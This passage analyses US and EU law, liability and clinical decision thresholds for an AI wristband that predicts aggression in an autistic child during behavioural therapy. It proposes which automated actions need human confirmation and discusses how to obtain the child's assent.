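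The way ABA is staffed suggests that legislators did not mean the AI act to cover it. The act also forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Unlicensed technicians deliver most ABA sessions, so the legality of those sessions would be in doubt if ABA counted as therapy. Legislators worried about unregulated chatbots are unlikely to have intended that. The exemption is therefore the more plausible reading, but a clinic should ask the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which enforces both laws, before risking a $10,000 penalty. A clinical psychologist who supervises the same kind of programme has a weaker claim to the exemption, because the AI act names her profession.

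A newer Illinois law definitely covers ABA. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0618*, in force since 24 July 2026, penalises any owner, officer or agent of an ABA business who makes clinical decisions about patients without a licence or an exemption. Illinois House Democrats' *Manley Effort to Strengthen Behavior Analyst Licensing Act Passes General Assembly* (2026) presents the law as a way to make explicit that only licensed clinicians decide on clinical care.

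The new provision is aimed at people who run companies, but it could also affect who sets the alert threshold. If an operations manager raises it from 0.7 to 0.8 because staff are tired of the buzzing, she changes which of Owen's episodes will bring an adult to him, which looks like a clinical decision. It is much less clear whether a supplier that ships the system with a default threshold could count as the clinic's agent.

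The technician can rely on an exemption in the same law for people who implement a treatment plan under a licensed analyst's "extended authority, direction, and supervision". She may offer the break card when the plan calls for it, but the exemption does not cover rewriting the plan. The licensing law expires on 1 January 2028 unless legislators renew it.

### Nevada, Colorado and the laws of 2026

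Nevada restricts clinicians more than Illinois does. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025, prohibits mental and behavioural health providers from using AI in care they provide directly to patients, even if they approve its output. They may use it for administrative tasks such as scheduling, but must personally check any billing records or session notes it helps to produce.

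The law applies only to the providers it lists, and behaviour analysts are not among them. A supervising psychologist in a Nevada clinic who used the wristband in Owen's treatment would therefore risk professional discipline under this law, but a behaviour analyst supervising in the same clinic would not.

A separate ban prohibits suppliers from offering AI specifically programmed to provide a service that would count as professional mental or behavioural health care if a person provided it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. The definition of such care includes the treatment and prevention of behavioural disorders. A program that only tells an adult to look at Owen probably would not fall within the ban, but one that decides when he should take a break might well. In that case, suppliers could not offer the program even though the analyst might be allowed to use it.

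Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. The state's education department must write a policy for school staff who use AI while providing behavioural health services to pupils, and the policy must include a way to assess how accurate and effective the AI is. A school would have to consult that policy before allowing the wristband.

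Colorado's law is the most specific about what supervision means during a session. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication only while the professional, the client and the system are interacting in real time, and requires the professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. If the real-time rule applied to Owen's tablet, an analyst who took part in the session by live video might satisfy it, but approving the break card last month or reading the record on Friday would not be enough.

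Colorado's AI law probably does not apply to a supervising clinician who is a behaviour analyst. The law binds people whom Colorado permits to provide psychotherapy, and its disciplinary provisions name psychologists, social workers, counsellors and similar professions (Colorado General Assembly). Colorado began to license behaviour analysts through a different law, which the governor signed on 2 June 2026, one day before the AI law was enacted. That law will also require them to carry professional liability insurance, according to the law firm Benesch (2026).

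Four other states passed laws in 2026. The dates below for those states and Colorado come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

| State | What the law restricts | Whom it binds | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | AI decisions, therapeutic communication and emotion detection; plans without approval | Listed professionals, with a catch-all | In force since 2025 |
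| Nevada | Any use of AI in direct care | Listed professionals; suppliers separately | In force since 1 July 2025 |
| Colorado | Therapeutic communication without the professional taking part live; plans without approval | People permitted to provide psychotherapy | In force since 12 August 2026 |
| Maine | Therapy by AI without a licensed professional | Anyone offering it | In force since 29 July 2026 |
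| Vermont | Independent delivery of mental health services by AI | Companies and other entities | In force since 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional | Developers and deployers | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Independent therapeutic decisions and treatment plans by AI | Licensed providers | In force from 1 January 2027 |

In most of these states, as in Illinois, whether the law covers an ABA clinic will depend on how it defines therapy or mental health services. According to Digital Health Insights, Vermont also exempts services approved by a research ethics or privacy board. This exemption could matter to a university team that wants to test live alerts.

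California's legislature passed a bill on AI and mental health professionals by 40 votes to none in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

The laws already in force may also change. In March 2026, the White House published a policy framework that urges Congress to override many state AI rules but leave states free to enforce their general child-protection laws. The state laws remain in force until Congress acts on the framework. The National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) notes that the framework does not directly address AI in mental health.

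### Why restraint cannot be a pre-authorised response in a hospital

Federal rules on restraint predate predictive wristbands and are clearer about what a person must decide. Hospitals that take part in Medicare must follow 42 CFR 482.13. Psychiatric residential facilities that treat people under 21 through Medicaid must follow separate rules, including 42 CFR 483.356 and 483.358. In both settings, staff need an order for restraint from a physician or another licensed practitioner authorised to give one. The practitioner may not write a standing order or an order for use "as needed". For a child of Owen's age, an order can last at most one hour.

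A pre-authorised response is in effect a standing order, because the clinician gives it before the occasion arises. Owen's analyst can write one for a two-minute break, but these rules forbid an instruction to hold Owen whenever the estimate passes 0.7. Having a technician press "confirm" wouldn't make that instruction permissible, since she is not a practitioner authorised to order restraint.

The alert would also be a poor reason for the order. The hospital rule permits restraint only to protect someone's immediate physical safety, and only when less restrictive measures would not work. A warning that a child might hit someone within three minutes does not establish immediate danger, especially if more than nine in ten warnings are false, as in the example of Owen's school day.

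These rules don't cover Owen's classroom or his outpatient clinic, where state law and local policy govern restraint. This gap is awkward because a classroom may have only a teacher and a technician, without the nurses and doctors who are nearby on a hospital ward. A clinic can adopt the hospital standard voluntarily. Any clinic that follows the federal rules, by choice or obligation, should check their current wording before writing a policy.

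### When the software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product and its manufacturer, not how the analyst practises. Whether the FDA regulates a product still affects her, because a product it does not regulate may never have had an independent review.

Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional who can review the basis for its recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. Owen's system would probably fail the second condition, because the wristband is roughly a signal acquisition system. It would also have difficulty meeting the first, because the person holding the phone is a technician who has seconds to act and cannot see why the number rose.

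A supplier can try to avoid FDA review by selling the band as a general wellness product that helps people notice stress. The National Law Review describes many AI companies presenting their products as either wellness tools or exempt decision support. The FDA has authorised more than 1,900 digital health devices, but its guidance is still changing, and lawyers dispute which mental-health products need authorisation. The analyst should ask what the supplier claims the band is for. If the answer is "general stress tracking", she can't assume the FDA has assessed whether it predicts aggression in autistic children.

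The version that puts the break card on the tablet automatically comes closer to physiologic closed-loop control, in which a device measures something in the body and adjusts treatment without human input, as some insulin pumps do. The FDA issued technical guidance for manufacturers of these devices in 2023. The guidance was probably not meant to cover Owen's tablet, which would change his schoolwork rather than a dose. Even if it applied, its recommendations concern design and testing, not when his analyst must confirm a break.

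Language-model tools such as ASDAgent, which choose the next teaching step, raise a different problem because their possible outputs are practically unlimited. An FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, including what clinical evidence to require and how manufacturers should monitor software that changes after release. The FDA has not yet issued definitive guidance on such products, according to the National Law Review.

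### The same wristband in a European school

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, already prohibits systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, unless they are for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably covers a wristband that reports a pupil's distress in class, so the school would need to rely on the exception.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, that exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress. A school that gave bands to a whole class to track pupils' moods would be unlikely to qualify, but a certified medical device that Owen wears as part of his own treatment would have a much better chance. Owen's school could also argue that his band is for safety because it is meant to prevent injuries. It would then have to explain why it needs a system that is usually wrong when staff can already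 watch for him pushing his worksheet away.

Changing the label from "distress" to "likely to hit" may help a European supplier less than one in Illinois, because the AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data.

Even if the medical or safety exception applies, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, so Article 14 on human oversight applies. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking), disregard an output and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A technician could fill this role, but only if she knows how often the alerts are wrong and her employer allows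 her to disregard them.

Article 14 does not require anyone to confirm each action in advance. The Act's strictest confirmation rule applies only to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where in most cases two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. Owen's break card could lawfully appear without confirmation if a competent person were able to step in.

Even this weaker duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. A European school in October 2026 must therefore obey the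 ban on emotion inference, but a system outside the ban does not yet have to meet the Act's standard for human oversight.

### Who is liable when a technician follows a wrong alert

The phone buzzes while Owen is working quietly. He is not about to hit, but the technician, who is in her first week with him, grabs his arm to prevent a hit and sprains his wrist. His parents want to know who is responsible.

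The Illinois and Nevada AI laws would not compensate the family, because the penalties go to the state and neither law gives an injured family a right to sue. In the United States, the parents' claim would usually rest on ordinary negligence. They would have to show that someone who owed Owen a duty of care failed to take reasonable care and injured him as a result. The details vary by state, and the family could bring a claim against several people at once.

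The technician is responsible for her own conduct. A court would consider whether the plan allowed her to hold the child, what her training had covered, and whether she looked at him before she acted. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the clinic or its insurer would probably pay. The analyst could also be liable if she approved a threshold without evidence, or if her plan told staff to respond to alerts without explaining how. Her absence from the room would not be a complete defence, because her instructions would have contributed to the injury.

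The parents could also sue the supplier for selling a defective product or making misleading claims about it, such as advertising an AUROC of 0.80 without mentioning that the figure depended on staff logging every episode. But the clinic's contract with the supplier may limit the clinic's own protection. CASP, drawing on work by the legal scholars Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, warns that some states have upheld licensing agreements that make the healthcare provider solely responsible for interpreting AI output correctly. Some state laws also exclude AI suppliers from the "healthcare providers" who can be held liable. The analyst should ask to see the contract, even if someone else at the clinic signs it.

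Professional guidelines could also count against her. The AIC-ABA statement that analysts are accountable for all AI outputs does not bind a court, but the parents' lawyer could cite it as evidence of what the profession expects. She might then be held responsible even though she can't inspect the program and never saw the alert.

Ignoring the phone's alerts is also risky. If the technician has already dismissed ten false alerts that day and the eleventh is correct, Owen may hurt another pupil, whose family will then have a time-stamped record of the ignored warning. None of these laws or codes sets a standard for how a reasonable technician responds to alerts that are wrong nine times in ten, or protects her for following or ignoring one.

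The treatment plan can fill part of that gap. The analyst can write in it that staff must look at Owen first, offer the card only if he is humming or pushing his work away, and never hold him because of an alert alone. The technician can then follow these instructions and later point to them. A court could still decide that the instructions were bad, and responsibility for that would fall mainly on the analyst and the clinic that employs her.

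## Deciding which actions need a clinician's confirmation

The instruction to look at Owen first, and never to hold him because of an alert alone, applies to only one kind of message. His analyst needs to make a similar decision about everything else the system could do or suggest, from dimming the lights to recommending more hours of therapy. Laws and professional codes leave most of these decisions to her. She can make them consistently by asking the same six questions about each action and then assigning it one of four levels of human control. This procedure is a reasoned proposal that nobody has tested in a clinic, and most of the published work it draws on is not about autism.

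### Six questions to ask about an action

1. How restrictive is it? A restrictive procedure limits a child's movement or liberty, removes something he values, or causes discomfort. Dimming a lamp normally does none of these. Holding Owen's arms limits his movement, and keeping back a sticker he has earned removes something he values.
2. Can anyone undo it? *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on software agents in regulated industries, points out that this depends on the action and not on who authorised it. An adult can turn the lights back up in a second. Nobody can take a sedative out of Owen's blood, even if a senior doctor approved the dose.
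3. How many seconds are available? The analyst should take the time between the alert and the behaviour, then subtract what a person needs to notice the alert, look at the child and act. Lin and colleagues report that bodily signals can predict challenging behaviour 60 to 80 seconds ahead on average, but an average can hide much shorter warnings.
4. What does a false alarm cost the child? She should count a whole day of them. One needless two-minute break hardly matters, but the 42 false alerts of the example school day would cost Owen 84 minutes of lessons. A cap of four breaks an hour would keep the loss to 48 minutes at most.
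5. Does anyone know the function of the behaviour? A break suits Owen because he hits to get out of work. For a child who hits to get attention, Romani and colleagues suggest that an adult with five to ten seconds' warning could prompt him to ask for it, or give it as soon as a precursor appears. If nobody knows why a child hits, the system can call an adult over but has no basis for choosing a response.
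6. Does the action carry out the plan or change it? Offering a break that the plan describes carries it out. Teaching Owen something new, or deciding that he should get fewer breaks, changes it.

The strictest answer sets the level. Dimming the lights is mild and easy to reverse, but if it is not in Owen's plan, the analyst has to agree before anyone adds it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, has a similar rule. The program should hand over to a person if any one of three conditions is met: its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the action would cost more than a set limit.

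A short warning is a good reason to prepare a response in advance. But if an action needs a person's judgement, the system shouldn't take it on its own, even when there are only ten seconds to respond.

### Four levels of human control

Some actions can be automatic within preset limits. The system takes them without asking, but the analyst has already written down how long each action may last, how often it may happen and during which activities it is allowed.

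Other actions can run automatically after a delay that gives an adult time to stop them. The system notifies an adult in the room of what it is about to do, waits perhaps ten seconds, and goes ahead unless the adult stops it. If the adult is tying another child's shoe and misses the message, the action happens anyway, so the analyst should use this level only for actions she would accept without anyone supervising them.

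An action that needs confirmation does not go ahead if nobody answers. The analyst names the person who confirms it. A technician can confirm an action that the plan already describes, but a change to the plan needs the analyst's confirmation.

Finally, there are actions the system should never start or even suggest. People may still take them under their own rules. A teacher can grab Owen if he runs towards a road, but the system should never send her a message suggesting that she hold him.

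At every level, the action stops if Owen refuses it.

### Thirteen actions and their levels

The table applies the six questions to Owen. Like the procedure, it is a reasoned proposal, not a published standard. The levels are minimums, so a clinic can require more human control.

| Action | Level | Who can stop it or must decide | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzz the technician's phone | Automatic within preset limits | Technician can silence it | It only informs her, though each alert takes some of her attention |
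| Dim the lights | Automatic within preset limits | Any adult can turn them up | It is mild and easy to reverse, if other pupils can still see to read |
| Offer the break card | Automatic with time to stop it | Technician | Owen hits to escape work, and a needless break costs him two minutes |
| Ease the task | Automatic with time to stop it | Technician | The plan lists the easier tasks, but frequent use would reduce what he learns |
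| Give the next teaching step in the plan | Automatic with time to stop it | Technician | Steps come too quickly to confirm one by one, and she can correct a poor one |
| Withhold a reward he has earned | Only after confirmation | Technician, if the plan allows it and she saw the behaviour | It removes something he values, and a prediction is not something he did |
| Clear the room | Only after confirmation | Adult in charge of the room | It disrupts everyone, singles him out and ends his work, which may reward hitting |
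| Call the emergency services | Only after confirmation | Any adult present | A false call could bring strangers or police to a frightened child |
| Add a new target behaviour | Only after confirmation | Analyst, with the family | It changes the plan |
| Change the alert threshold | Only after confirmation | Analyst | It changes which episodes bring an adult to him |
| Increase therapy hours | Never started by the system | Analyst and family | It takes up his free time and earns the clinic money |
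| Give as-needed medication | Never started by the system | Prescriber and the person authorised to give it | Nobody can undo a dose |
| Hold him physically | Never started by the system | Trained staff, under the restraint rules | It is highly restrictive, can injure him, and needs a danger that a person can see |

Some of these placements are open to argument. If the only adult in the room doesn't answer, she is usually busy with Owen, and the wristband can't show why she is silent because it measures only his body. That is a reason for the system not to call the emergency services itself, though a clinic might want it to. Confirming the call should take one tap and need nobody else's permission, and she can also call without waiting for the system.

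Increasing therapy hours is not urgent, so software could calculate a recommendation from Owen's progress for the analyst to accept or refuse. The objection is that the clinic has a financial interest in the recommendation, because it bills for those hours and also chooses the software. Providers and federal officials already disagree about how many hours a child should have, and the software's recommendation would make one side's answer look like a measurement.

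The level of supervision an action needs can also depend on the child. For a boy who hits to get attention, the break card should appear only after a clinician confirms it, if at all.

The entry for teaching steps also assumes that the program chooses from steps the analyst has written, but ASDAgent, the language-model program, writes its own sentences. A technician has a real chance to stop such a sentence if she reads it before saying it to Owen, and much less chance if a loudspeaker says it.

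### How the levels compare with published scales

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person has full control, and at level 10 the machine acts without telling anyone. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes two levels that closely match the proposal. At level 5, the machine carries out its preferred action if the user approves. At level 6, the user has a set time to veto the action before the machine carries it out.

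However, a single number describes a whole system poorly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Owen's wristband acquires the information and a program analyses it, both without human help. His analyst chooses the action when she writes the rule, and the tablet carries it out. A supplier who calls this system "semi-autonomous" has not told her which of these steps are automated. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, also warns that a single label can hide such differences, and recommends that developers report who approves high-risk actions, who can override the machine and who remains accountable.

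Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the ten levels for a different reason. They place human control and automation on a single line, which implies that more of one means less of the other, and he argues that good design can provide plenty of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. He adds that Sheridan himself was surprised by how seriously people took the list. A break card with strict limits could offer a modest amount of both, since the tablet acts alone but only within a rule that the analyst can rewrite.

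*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, which are, in order of increasing autonomy, operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a designer's choice, separate from how capable the program is. This distinction is useful when a supplier announces that a new version is more accurate and can therefore do more by itself. Better accuracy reduces false alarms, but it doesn't make a physical hold less restrictive.

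*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a paper on software agents, is the closest match to the proposal. In its scheme, an agent carries out clearly safe actions, refuses harmful ones and asks a person about those that are uncertain or could have a large effect. The paper criticises systems that require confirmation for broad categories of action, because they interrupt people over trivial actions such as writing to a scratch file. A clinic would make the same mistake if it required confirmation for everything the tablet does.

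*SAFETY SENTRY* proposes that the agent detect risky or uncertain situations as it works. This suits a clinic less well, because the technician needs to know before the session which actions will require her confirmation. An analyst who lets the program decide when it needs supervision also gives up one of the decisions she is responsible for.

### What clinicians say

There seems to be no published study of which automated actions behaviour analysts would want to confirm. Opinions from industry are easier to find. TechRadar's *AI in behavioral healthcare*, by the chief technology officer of InStride, argues that scheduling and billing can run with little supervision but that a person should make the final decision on clinical matters. He would also rule out AI having direct, unsupervised contact with patients in sensitive contexts, which probably excludes a tablet that shows Owen a break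 card with no adult nearby. He is an executive writing about his own industry, so this is weak evidence of what clinicians think.

Doctors need less certainty about a diagnosis before treating it when needless treatment would do less harm and delay would do more. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes, they may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

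### When acting on an alert pays

A simple formula expresses the same idea. Let p be the chance that an alert is right, B the benefit of acting if it is right, and C the harm of acting if it is wrong. On average, acting on an alert gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It pays when the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when:

p > C / (B + C)

In the example school day, about 7% of the flags were correct, so C must be below about one thirteenth of B (0.07 / 0.93 ≈ 0.075). A two-minute break might well meet this condition, but a physical hold would not, because being held for no reason is far more than a thirteenth as bad as the hit it was meant to prevent.

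Pauker and Kassirer brought this threshold into medicine nearly 50 years ago, but few clinicians use it, partly because they must first assign values to B and C. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) reverse the calculation. The clinician starts with p and works out (1 − p)/p, which is how many times worse it must be to do nothing when action is needed than to act when it isn't, for action to be worthwhile. Their example is a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be worthwhile only if under-treating her were at least 16 times as bad as over-treating her, and they judge that it isn't.

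For Owen at 7%, the figure is 13. The analyst can ask whether missing a chance to prevent a hit is at least 13 times as bad as interrupting him for nothing. Nixon and colleagues suggest considering each kind of consequence separately, starting with the most important. She might begin with injury, then lost learning, then how Owen feels about being interrupted.

### What a quick look is worth

A human check can greatly change the answer. Suppose the technician looks at Owen after each alert, recognises 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Out of 100 alerts, 7 are true and 93 are false. She acts on about 6.3 true alerts and 9.3 false ones, so about 40% of her actions are right. C can now be as high as two thirds of B. However, the check delays her response, and she wrongly dismisses a tenth of the true alerts.

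These 90% figures are invented, and both may be too high. According to Lin and colleagues, some autistic children show physiological signs of distress while their behaviour looks calm. If the boy is one of them, the technician would dismiss a true alert. She may also dismiss fewer false alerts if the buzz makes ordinary humming look like distress. If she dismissed only half of the false alerts, only 12% of her actions would be right.

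A measure called net benefit can also help determine whether the alert is needed at all. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, uses this measure, which counts correct detections and subtracts false ones, weighted by how much harm each does. A detector is useful only if it does better than both treating everyone and treating nobody.

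In Owen's classroom, treating everyone means acting all day, such as by keeping the lights dim. The table uses the example day, when the detector flagged about 38 of the 48 positive moments and 506 of the 1,392 negative ones. The check is the technician's 90% check. In the last column, it takes so long that the action does only half as much good.

| Harm of a needless action, compared with the benefit of a needed one | Best policy if the check costs no time | Best policy if the check halves the benefit |
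|---|---|---|
| 1/200 | Act all day | Act all day |
| 1/50 | Act after a check | Act automatically on each flag |
| 1/10 | Act after a check | Act after a check |
| 1/2 | Act after a check | Do not act |
| Equal | Do not act | Do not act |

Automatic action is the best option in only one cell, where a needless action does little harm and a check takes up valuable time. If a technician is sitting beside Owen and can glance at him, checking is better at every level of harm where an alert is useful at all. If dim lights help him and do almost no harm, the teacher can keep them dim without the wristband.

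The calculation leaves out the attention that checking takes from the technician, so it favours checking. It also adds up harm moment by moment, which is reasonable for lights but not for breaks, because a boy on a break all day would learn nothing.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no separate term for how well the action works. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) provides one for treatments that aim to prevent the event that defines the problem, such as another blood clot in someone who has already had one. An alert about Owen is similar because it predicts the hit that the break is supposed to prevent. In such cases, the usual formula can count the same harm twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead take the person's tendency to have such events as given, and divide the harm of the treatment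 by the share of events it prevents. The treatment is worthwhile if the risk of an event is higher than this figure.

Suppose a break does a fiftieth as much harm as a hit. If breaks prevent half of Owen's hits, the threshold is 4%, so an alert that is right 7% of the time is good enough. If breaks prevent only a fifth of his hits, the threshold is 10% and the same alert is not good enough. Nobody knows which estimate is closer for breaks offered after a wristband alert. Romani and colleagues found no clear research showing that just-in-time intervention keeps children and carers safe during behavioural treatment.

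The result also depends on whose values are used. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how much the patient minds the treatment's harms compared with the illness. Owen may hate having his drawing interrupted far more than his teacher imagines, and the pupil he might hit would choose a different weight from either of them.

People also misjudge the probability. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated how likely patients were to have a disease, both before and after a test. An analyst who assumes an alert is right half the time will think almost any response is worthwhile, so she should use the figure from her own silent trial. That figure is still an average, and an estimate of 0.95 may deserve more trust than one just above 0.7.

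The formula treats each alert as a separate event, but Owen learns from all of them. If the system gives him a break while he is humming happily, he may learn something the analyst never intended. A favourable result from the formula also doesn't make every action acceptable. Even if a detector were so accurate that holding children before they had done anything was beneficial on average, holding a calm child would still be wrong. The table therefore excludes some actions from the system's control, however accurate it is.

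### Sixty seconds' warning and no analyst in the building

The hardest ordinary case is a short warning when the clinician is unavailable. Owen's band raises an alert that he will hit someone in 60 seconds, but his analyst is with another family across town and may not answer in time.

The technician beside Owen has enough time to act. If she takes five seconds to notice the buzz, ten to look at him and ten to reach him and prompt the card, his break begins 35 seconds before the hit would have come. She shouldn't have to invent the response, so the analyst can write a pre-authorised one and the technician can confirm that the situation matches the one it describes. The pre-authorised response might contain the following.

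- It applies during schoolwork, when a technician who has practised it with Owen is in the room.
- After an alert, she looks for humming, pushing the paper away or a sudden stop in his work. If she sees none of these, she does nothing and records that.
- If she sees one of them, she prompts the break card as she would under his ordinary plan.
- She may do this after an alert at most four times an hour. Owen can still ask for a break himself at any time. If she reaches the limit, she calls the analyst, because the plan may not be working.
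- It does not apply if he has a fever or has recently changed medication.
- It expires after four weeks unless the analyst renews it.

This divides the decision between the analyst and the technician according to what each knows. The analyst knows why Owen hits and which responses are safe, and she can think about them without being interrupted by a phone alert. The technician can see whether he is upset. Counting a sudden stop in his work as a sign of distress may also help the technician notice distress that he doesn't show in more obvious ways.

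The arrangement fails if the adult present can't do her part. A substitute teacher who has never met Owen doesn't know what his humming means, so the alert should only prompt her to go to him. If the technician is busy and doesn't answer, or if the warning comes only ten seconds ahead when she needs 25, nothing should happen automatically and staff should follow the ordinary plan.

The action in a pre-authorised response must also be acceptable in itself. The analyst cannot approve a physical hold in advance, for the same reasons that standing orders for restraint are unlawful in hospitals. If a response would be unacceptable when the alert is wrong, giving a technician a few seconds to think is not an adequate safeguard.

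### How far to automate

The strongest argument for letting the system do more is speed. Shneiderman cites airbags and implanted defibrillators, which have to act before any person could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical when decisions come too quickly, and that human error can add to the risk. If a child's episodes usually start ten seconds after the first detectable sign, an alert that waits for confirmation will seldom help him.

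Many clinics lose most of their technicians within a year, but a tablet keeps offering the break card in the same way when one technician replaces another. This consistency would be especially useful when treatment changes, because staff have to follow the new procedure carefully just when they are most likely to get hurt. Romani and colleagues cite a study in which severe behaviour temporarily came back in 19 of 25 cases after such changes.

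Clinics also have too few people to confirm every action. One technician can't check on four children at once, so if a clinic requires confirmation for everything, some children may get no response at all. Shneiderman warns against too much human control as well as too much automation. In his examples, machines prevent human mistakes, such as a pilot engaging reverse thrust before landing. A tablet could similarly block a fifth break in an hour that a tired technician would have allowed.

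The first objection is to the comparison with airbags. Shneiderman says that machines that act too fast for human intervention need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in large-scale use. Behavioural alerts for autistic children haven't even had a field trial. The wristband also responds to a predicted hit that probably won't happen, whereas an airbag responds to a crash that is already happening.

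Automation can also fail in ways that the people around it don't understand. In the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic control system relied on a single sensor, and Boeing didn't describe the system in the manual or train pilots to override it. Two of the planes crashed. The stakes in Owen's classroom are far lower, but a technician who doesn't know why Owen's worksheet has disappeared can't tell whether to bring it back.

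Letting the tablet give breaks automatically could also work against the therapy. Owen's plan is supposed to teach him to ask another person for a break, because he will need to do this at home, on the bus and in any classroom where he has no wristband. If the tablet detects his distress and gives him the break, he may hit less often but get less practice in asking. An adult who prompts him to hand her the card responds more slowly than the tablet but gives him that practice.

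For now, it is better for the technician to confirm Owen's break whenever she is beside him, even though the table permits the tablet to act unless she stops it. The analyst could allow the automatic version later if his record shows that alerts often come too late for the technician to act, that breaks prevent hits, and that he is still learning to ask for them. For a child who injures himself within seconds of the first sign, the analyst might reasonably allow a mild automatic response sooner.

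## The child's assent and the family's consent

Every action in the analyst's table stops if Owen refuses it, so the adults around him need to recognise a refusal. The analyst can judge that a break is safe and likely to help, but her approval can't replace his, because only Owen knows whether the band itches or whether he minds that it alerts adults when he is upset. His parents give consent, the legal permission to treat him. Assent is Owen's own agreement, in words or behaviour, and he can withdraw it at any moment.

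*Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* points out that consent is legally binding and assent is not. The behaviour analysts' ethics code asks for assent only when applicable, but the paper argues that assent is always applicable. It also cites a review of 187 behaviour-analytic studies that included assent procedures. Only 28 described them in detail, so clinics have few good procedures to copy.

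*Why children's research assent matters*, a 2026 paper, argues that researchers must always respect a child's dissent and should not treat its absence as assent. Clinicians can claim more latitude than researchers because therapy is supposed to benefit the child. But wristband alerts are still unproven, so for now the research standard suits them better.

### How children who speak little say no

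Owen can say "no", but many of the children these wristbands are meant for can't. Taylor, Peura and colleagues (2025), in *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity*, describe how they looked for assent in such children. They offered a wristband to 77 autistic inpatients aged 5 to 21, just over half of whom spoke very little. All had been admitted to one of three hospitals because of aggression or self-injury.

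Research staff picked a time when the child was usually calm. They explained the study through whatever the child used to communicate, such as gestures, pictures or a speech device, and let the child explore the band before they asked to put it on. They then watched for signs of refusal: spoken objections such as "No", more unhappy sounds, scratching at the band, trying to take it off, and turning away or hiding when the researchers came near.

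If staff saw discomfort, they tried to make the band easier to accept, and stopped trying if the discomfort continued. The child could cover the band with a sweatband in a colour he chose. A member of staff he liked could encourage him, picture cards could show him the steps, and sometimes he could earn food or time on an iPad.

Fifty-nine of the 77 children wore the band for at least one 15-minute session without trouble. The other 18 rejected it, removed it or became distressed. Among the 40 who spoke very little, 24 wore it, compared with 35 of the other 37. (The paper's text reports a weaker statistical result for this difference than its table does, but the counts support the table.) So the children whose distress is hardest for adults to read, and who might gain most from a sensor, were the most likely to refuse one. A 15-minute session is also a weak test of whether children would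 tolerate a system meant to run all day.

Taylor and colleagues report that 79% of the wearers chose a sweatband, and that encouragement from familiar staff helped 29% and food helped 18%. These percentages are best treated as approximate, because they don't match whole numbers of children out of 59, though they would fit a group of 34.

Other studies had fewer refusals. Imbiriba and colleagues enrolled 86 young people, and only 8 could not wear the sensor. Staff attributed some of these cases to "general behavioral noncompliance", a label that treats a child's refusal as a fault in his behaviour. Bergwerff and colleagues note that all 20 inpatients in the 2019 study tolerated the band, although 17 of them spoke very little. A clinic therefore can't use how much a child talks to predict whether he will accept a sensor.

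Clinicians can also seek a child's assent actively, rather than only watching for refusal. *Before the Potty Party*, a paper on toilet training, suggests watching whether the child walks towards the activity, letting him stick a happy or sad face on a picture of it, or letting him try part of the procedure first. Owen could put a happy or sad face on a photograph of the wristband.

### Persuading a child to wear it

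Rewards and gradual exposure, often called desensitisation, can help a child who dislikes a new texture, but they can also wear down a refusal. Assent is supposed to be uncoerced, and if Owen gets a biscuit only while the band is on, he may be agreeing only to get the biscuit. The analyst can lessen the problem by rewarding him for trying the band, whether or not he keeps it on.

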